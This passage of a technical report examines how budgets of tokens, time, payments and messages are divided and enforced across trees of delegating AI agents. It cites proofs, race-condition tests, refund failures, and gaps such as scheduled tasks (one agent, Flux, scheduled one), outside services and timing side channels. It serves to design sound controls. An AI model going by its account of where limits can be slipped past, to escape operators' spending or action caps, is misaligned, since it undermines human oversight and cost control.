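| First delegation | 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 |
| Second delegation | 25 | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 12,500 |
| Third delegation | 125 | 300 | 300 | None | 37,500 |

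The last column adds up to 100,000. An agent with 300 tokens can barely read its instructions, so in practice the parents would start fewer subagents. If the job needs 156 agents with 100,000 tokens each, the operator has to give the first agent 15.6 million tokens, and so sees the total before the work starts.

### Several resources at once

Talluri and colleagues apply the rule to six quantities: iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs between agents. The rule has to hold for each quantity separately, because spare tokens can't make up for a lack of time.

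In their example, a parent has 30 iterations, 100 calls and five retries, and its three subagents receive all of them. The subagents also receive 160,000 of the parent's 500,000 tokens, 210 of its 300 seconds and two of its three handoffs. No total exceeds the parent's budget, but the parent has no iterations left in which to use its remaining 340,000 tokens. The rule should therefore also count the agent's own use of resources.

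Time needs different treatment from tokens. The three subagents have 120, 60 and 30 seconds, a total of 210, but they can finish in 120 seconds if they run side by side. If the operator only wants the job done by a deadline, it's enough to stop any subagent from running past its parent's end time. Adding the seconds is also safe, but stricter than necessary. Adding makes sense for processor time, because two processes that each run for a minute use two minutes in total.

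### Why the first agent's budget bounds the tree

Let T be the total resources that an agent and its descendants use. We can prove that T ≤ B for every agent in the tree by starting at the leaves and working up.

An agent without subagents spends only c, and the rule requires c ≤ B, so the claim holds for it. Now take an agent with subagents, and suppose the claim already holds for each of them. Their subtrees then spend T₁ ≤ B₁, T₂ ≤ B₂ and so on, which gives

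T = c + T₁ + ... + Tₖ ≤ c + B₁ + ... + Bₖ ≤ B

The claim therefore holds for this agent too. Repeating the step at each level extends the claim to the first agent, so its budget bounds the whole tree. This bound doesn't depend on the number of agents or levels, so a fourth level of delegation wouldn't raise it. If there are several resources, the same argument applies to each one.

The proof relies on two conditions that software has to enforce. Every agent must stay within its own budget, which is difficult if the amount a call uses is unknown until it ends. The sum must also include every allowance the agent has handed out. If a subagent fails, the allowance for its replacement has to come from what the parent has left. The parent may take back the unused part of the failed subagent's allowance, but only once that subagent can no longer use it.

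### Resource containers and gas

Operating systems had a similar accounting problem. In 1999, Gaurav Banga, Peter Druschel and Jeffrey Mogul proposed resource containers for web servers. One process on a server may handle many customers, and one customer's request may involve several processes, so measuring each process's resource use doesn't show how much each customer uses. A container tracks all the resources used for one activity, whichever processes do the work. Containers can be nested, and the outer container's limits apply to those inside it.

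Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called smart contracts, charges for computation in units called gas. The user sets a limit in advance, and a contract that calls another passes on some of the gas it has left. If a call runs out, the network undoes its changes but still charges for the gas. Khan, whose survey of cost complaints the previous section described, points out that Ethereum's own rules determine what each operation costs, whereas the price of an agent's model call depends on the provider's count of tokens, which arrives afterwards. A scaffold also can't undo an email an agent has already sent.

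### Paying after the call

Ye and Tan's software adds up an agent's token use after each action and halts the agent if it has exceeded its budget. They tested it on 50 research topics, with a team of three agents that gathered, analysed and reported information and shared at most 100,000 tokens per topic. The agents' allowances never added up to more than this limit, so Ye and Tan report zero violations of the conservation law. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The violation count therefore covers only how the software divided the budget, while the proof also requires each agent to stay within its share.

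The possible excess grows with the number of agents. If each of the 125 agents at the bottom of the example tree made one 5,000-token call before anything checked its 300-token allowance, they would use 625,000 tokens, over six times the budget of the whole tree.

Khan's budget software instead reserves the most a call could cost before making it, refuses the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget, and returns the unused part afterwards. Khan tested this with a two-cent cap on an agent that kept retrying a task. Five existing mechanisms, three that limited steps or turns and two that checked the cost after each call, exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs. The version with reservations never exceeded it.

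However, reservations tie up money. Khan's default estimate reserved a median of 2.5 times a call's actual cost and a mean of about six times. Having the provider count the prompt's tokens beforehand brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

A reservation also works only if it covers the most a call can use. Khan warns that providers charge for the hidden reasoning of some models, and that the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover it. If a scaffold reserves 3,000 tokens for a prompt and a short answer, and the model first reasons for 20,000 tokens, the reservation is far too small. For such models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls over reasoning. The count can also be wrong if the scaffold cancels a reply and never receives its usage record, or if the provider changes its prices during a run.

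### Three subagents and one balance

Even a correct estimate doesn't help if several subagents check the same balance before any of them has paid. Khan built a small test of this, counting money in thousandths of a cent. The parent had 60 units, each of its three subagents estimated that its call would cost 31, and the actual cost was 23. Each subagent compared its estimate with the full 60 and went ahead. Together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 runs, while none of four more careful versions exceeded the cap:

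| How the subagents shared the budget | Budget | Subagents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| One balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one subagent at a time check the balance and reserve from it. The first reserved 31 units, which left 29, so the software refused the other two. The locked Rust version used only one unit because its prompt was shorter. With separate shares of 20 units, no subagent ran because each one's estimate exceeded its share. The budget of 60 was enough for two calls, so the careful versions were safe partly because they left some of the budget unused.

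Khan set the model to answer as predictably as possible, so the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. The test shows how the race happens, but not how often it occurs in real systems.

Because a programmer can forget a lock, Khan wrote the budget in Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The program can't copy a budget, and splitting one replaces it with two smaller ones. Khan translated the faulty program into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. This approach had no advantage for a single agent, because a four-line Python counter with the same estimates also stayed within its cap.

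### Refunds that come too early

Taking back an allowance is risky when a subagent stops responding, since it may still be working. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments. The parent allocates one each to workers A and B, and B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. Eventually the parent assumes that A has failed and gives its payment to B, which spends it. Then A's original request goes through. The system has made three payments on a budget of two, although every allocation looked correct at the time.

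Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because whatever the time limit, the parent can't tell a request that never arrived from one whose answer is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is proof of what happened. All payments pass through a gateway, which can confirm that it made a payment. It can also certify that it hasn't made the payment and will reject the request if it arrives later. The money becomes available again only after the gateway certifies this. If no proof ever comes, the money stays locked or the system writes it off.

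A similar error can occur when branches of the tree merge. Suppose two subagents send their results to the same reviewer, each with a note that 10,000 tokens remain. If both notes refer to the same 10,000 tokens, a reviewer that adds them will count 20,000. Zhu and Wang's system lets an agent combine budgets only if they have no tokens in common.

Agents can't always share a balance if the connection between them fails. If only one payment remains and they can't contact each other, letting both make it risks a second payment. The system has to assign the payment to one agent in advance, even though the other may turn out to need it more.

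### Negative allowances and fresh budgets

The proof assumes that no allowance is negative. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that controls the order in which an agent may use its tools and divides the agent's budget when the agent delegates work. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. Giving a subagent −50 tokens from a budget of 100 would have left the parent with 150. The two amounts would still have added up to 100, so checking only the sum would not have caught the error. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and at least zero, and doesn't let a subagent have an unlimited amount of any resource that is limited for its parent.

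Retries can also enlarge a budget if each attempt starts with a new allowance. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a system that defends against attackers who trick agents into wasting tokens, for example by returning endless error messages. Before the work starts, trusted software divides the task into a fixed set of parts, and it later gives each part one allowance. The agent can change its plan within a part but can't add parts or renew an allowance. If a part runs out or fails, any further attempt draws on a single recovery pool for the whole task, which nobody can refill during the run. This prevents the kind of reset that gives a 50-step agent another 50 steps, but it also stops the agent from dividing the task in a way the software didn't anticipate.

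### Charging every ancestor or lending in advance

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that charges each agent's resource use to that agent and to every agent above it. If a subagent three levels below the first agent uses 500 tokens, the counts for the subagent, its parent, its grandparent and the first agent all rise by 500. The first agent's count therefore covers the whole tree. When a call may have happened but it is unclear how much it used, the system charges the maximum it had reserved.

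With this method, the limits of several subagents can add up to more than their parent's budget, since the parent's own count still limits their total use. A slow subagent doesn't tie up tokens it isn't using, but a fast one can use tokens the others need. Khan saw such uneven use in a trial where four subagents shared five cents. They spent four cents in total, but one made 11 calls and another only two.

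In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), an agent that starts a subagent lends it some of its own budget, which is called fuel and counted in model calls. The system refuses a loan larger than what the agent has left. When the subagent retires, its loan goes back to the parent. Each subagent can rely on its own share, but this leaves some fuel unused while other agents run short.

### What supports each design

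| Design | Evidence that it keeps to the budget | What it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and Tan | 50 trials with three agents, in which the allowances never exceeded the total | One call can exceed an agent's allowance |
| Talluri and colleagues | A proof by induction, and a check of the whole plan before the first model call | Every tool call has a known, fixed cost |
| Khan | Compiler tests, and 382 live sessions without overspending | Estimates are never too low, and the whole tree runs in one process |
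| Zhang | Tests mainly of permissions and of recovery after crashes | The software that connects agents to outside services works as declared |
| Eisenach and colleagues | A computer-checked proof for one batch of loans | Later loans and repayments need a further proof |
| Zhu and Wang | Proofs, automated checks of small models, and tests with deliberate crashes | Every payment or other counted action goes through the gateway, which enforces a maximum charge |

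Eisenach and colleagues prove that when an agent makes several loans at once, the loans plus the fuel it has left don't exceed its original limit. A computer has checked this proof against the code that runs, which is a stronger guarantee than a proof on paper about a simplified model. But the proof covers only the moment when the loans are made, and the refund problem arises later. Zhu and Wang's proofs cover every moment, including crashes and late replies, but a company that uses their design still has to show that its own software meets the proofs' assumptions.

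Talluri and colleagues' method can check a plan before it uses any resources and reject it if it would exceed the budget. The time this check takes grows linearly with the size of the plan. However, the resources a language model uses are rarely fixed. When they vary, the method guarantees only that the expected total stays within the budget, so a single run can exceed it.

Budgets can also make agents less successful. Ye and Tan tested a pair of agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, on 70 programming problems. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the pair used 90% fewer tokens than with no token limit and up to six rounds, but solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. The difference in problems solved wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. The test also can't separate the effect of the token limit from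 that of the round limit.

All this evidence comes from small trees. Ye and Tan used three agents, and the largest group in Khan's tests had eight subagents. In a tree of 156 agents, parallel calls and lost replies could make the count wrong at many more points.

### Processes that use no tokens

A token budget doesn't limit the work done by ordinary programs. L3M encourages agents to turn repeated work into programs, such as one that reads every file in a folder and collects the unfinished tasks. Reading the files uses no fuel. The program may start subagents, but only with fuel that the agent that wrote it could have lent them. Chen and colleagues set separate limits on the number of tool calls, how long each may take and how much text it may return, because their token count doesn't include these.

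Agent libOS also records the running time, processor time and memory of programs that agents start, and how much data those programs read and write. It counts this usage against every agent above the program in the tree. A script checking the office's 10,000 documents would therefore use up part of a budget even if it never called a model.

Such a system can count a process's resource use only if it can trace the process to an agent. If an agent adds a task to the computer's scheduler, as Flux did in the trial of six agents, the scheduler starts the process later, and a system that follows only the agent's direct descendants would miss it. The builder could make scheduling tasks a separate permission, or require each scheduled task to have its own budget and end date. Both options depend on recognizing which actions create lasting work, and defining a subagent raises the same difficulty.

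### Work done elsewhere

An agent may send one short request to an outside service that then works for hours. It could rent a computer, start a large database query or ask another company's agent for a report. The requesting agent's system records only one call and a few hundred tokens. Zhang notes that the token counts in Agent libOS do not record what providers bill, or even how many requests they received.

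The provider can measure its own part of the work. Khan points out that spending limits on a provider's account are stronger than any limit in the agent's software, because the agent's code can't bypass them. But each limit covers only one provider and can't divide the money between subagents in the same session. Khan recommends setting an account limit as the overall cap and giving individual agents budgets within it. A company with accounts at four providers would still have to divide its total between them in advance, just as a parent agent divides its budget between subagents.

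### Work after the episode and in other runs

A tree's account normally closes when its last agent stops. If an agent spends 80,000 tokens writing a program that then runs every night for a year, the account records only those 80,000 tokens. When an agent ends, L3M removes its permissions and retires its subagents, so they can't continue under the old grant. L3M can't recall files or messages that have already left the computer. To count later work, the operator would have to give the program its own budget and name someone to pay for its runs.

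Separate runs cause a similar gap. If each of the office's 250 episodes is the first agent of a new tree with 100,000 tokens, the whole job can use 25 million, because the conservation rule applies within each tree and does not limit their sum. The simplest remedy is to give the job its own account, from which every episode receives its allowance. The job then takes the place of the first agent in the proof.

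This works only if someone knows which episodes belong together. An operator who writes a restart loop can easily give all its episodes one account, but a provider often can't group them. If the episodes run on different computers, they also need a shared record of the balance that survives crashes. Khan outlines a service for this but doesn't build it. Zhu and Wang's design is meant for this case.

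### Whether a total limits what an agent can achieve

Even a perfectly measured token budget limits only how much text the models read and write. An agent can delete a company's database with one short command, or write a program that makes a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi. A better model may also achieve more with the same budget, as Carlini's attempts to build a compiler with successive Claude models suggest. An operator who sets a budget by watching one model may therefore underestimate what its successor can do.

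Zhang keeps permissions and budgets separate for a related reason. A budget limits how often an agent may do what it already has permission to do, but having tokens left never authorizes an action, so an agent without permission to change the database can't do so even with a million tokens. An agent with permission doesn't necessarily need a large budget, since the change may take only a hundred tokens.

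Budgets can limit results more directly by counting them. Zhu and Wang's examples include a purchasing agent that may spend $500 and an agent that may make 20 changes to a running system. If every payment goes through the gateway, the purchasing agent can't spend more than $500, however many subagents it starts. The limit of 20 changes is weaker because changes differ so much. One might correct a spelling mistake, and another might install a program that makes thousands of further changes by a route the gateway doesn't control.

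Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to information. In their example, one agent can read a company's private code but has no internet access. It can only send messages to a second agent, which can search the web but can't see the code. If the first agent's messages total k bytes, everything the second agent sends out can reveal at most 8k bits about the code. A single 100-byte question could reveal at most 800 bits, no matter how many searches follow. This limit holds only if the messages have a fixed length and the agents have no other way to communicate, since even the timing of a message could carry information. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a budget.

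This kind of limit suits payments and messages because an agent can't make a payment or send a message without using up the unit that the budget counts. It doesn't suit document checking, since a script can check any number of documents without using a token. The office could still allow its agents 20 emails to customers in total. That limit would hold for a tree of any size, as long as every agent and script has to go through the counter to reach the mail server.
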